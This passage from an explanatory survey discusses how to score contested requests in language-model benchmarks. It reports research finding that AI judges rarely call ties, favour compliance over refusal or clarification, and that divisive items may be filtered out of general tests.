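| Present a range of views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a stated perspective | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match the shares of answers | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of these papers tested whether a model presents the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, though this survey isn't exhaustive. The gap matters for benchmarks of contested requests because a reply could cover the main views in one country and omit those in another.

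The scoring method should depend on what the model is meant to do. Distance suits a model that estimates public opinion, and coverage suits one that should present several views. For a model that follows a stated perspective, researchers need to check that its answers move closer to those of people who hold that perspective, because a model whose answers change might only be exaggerating a stereotype.

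### When to leave split items out

Sometimes a team has no fair way to score a contested item. Many chatbot tests use an AI judge to choose the better of two responses, and Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that such a judge rarely treats disagreement among people as a reason to call a tie. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs on which people had opposite preferences and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

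The judge also favoured compliance when people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse. It preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. In a separate test with vague requests, responses that answered several possible interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer could have good reasons to want a cautious refusal or a clarifying question, but the model would lose points for either.

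Zhang and colleagues then looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They used a reward model to estimate how much people would disagree about the responses of five leading chatbots, and read the 50 requests with the highest estimates. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a chatbot asked for clarification, and it lost in five of those.

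The researchers propose removing divisive requests from general tests that use AI judges. This is a principled use of filtering because it removes items the judge can't score fairly, but the method for finding those items is still crude. The same kind of reward model was unreliable at spotting split pairs in HelpSteer2, so it would miss many divisive requests and remove some clear ones. Removal makes more sense for a test of general ability than for a test of safety or values, where contested requests are part of what the team wants to measure. For a safety or values test, a team could keep these requests in a separate set and have people score the responses against a written policy that says when a refusal or a question is acceptable.
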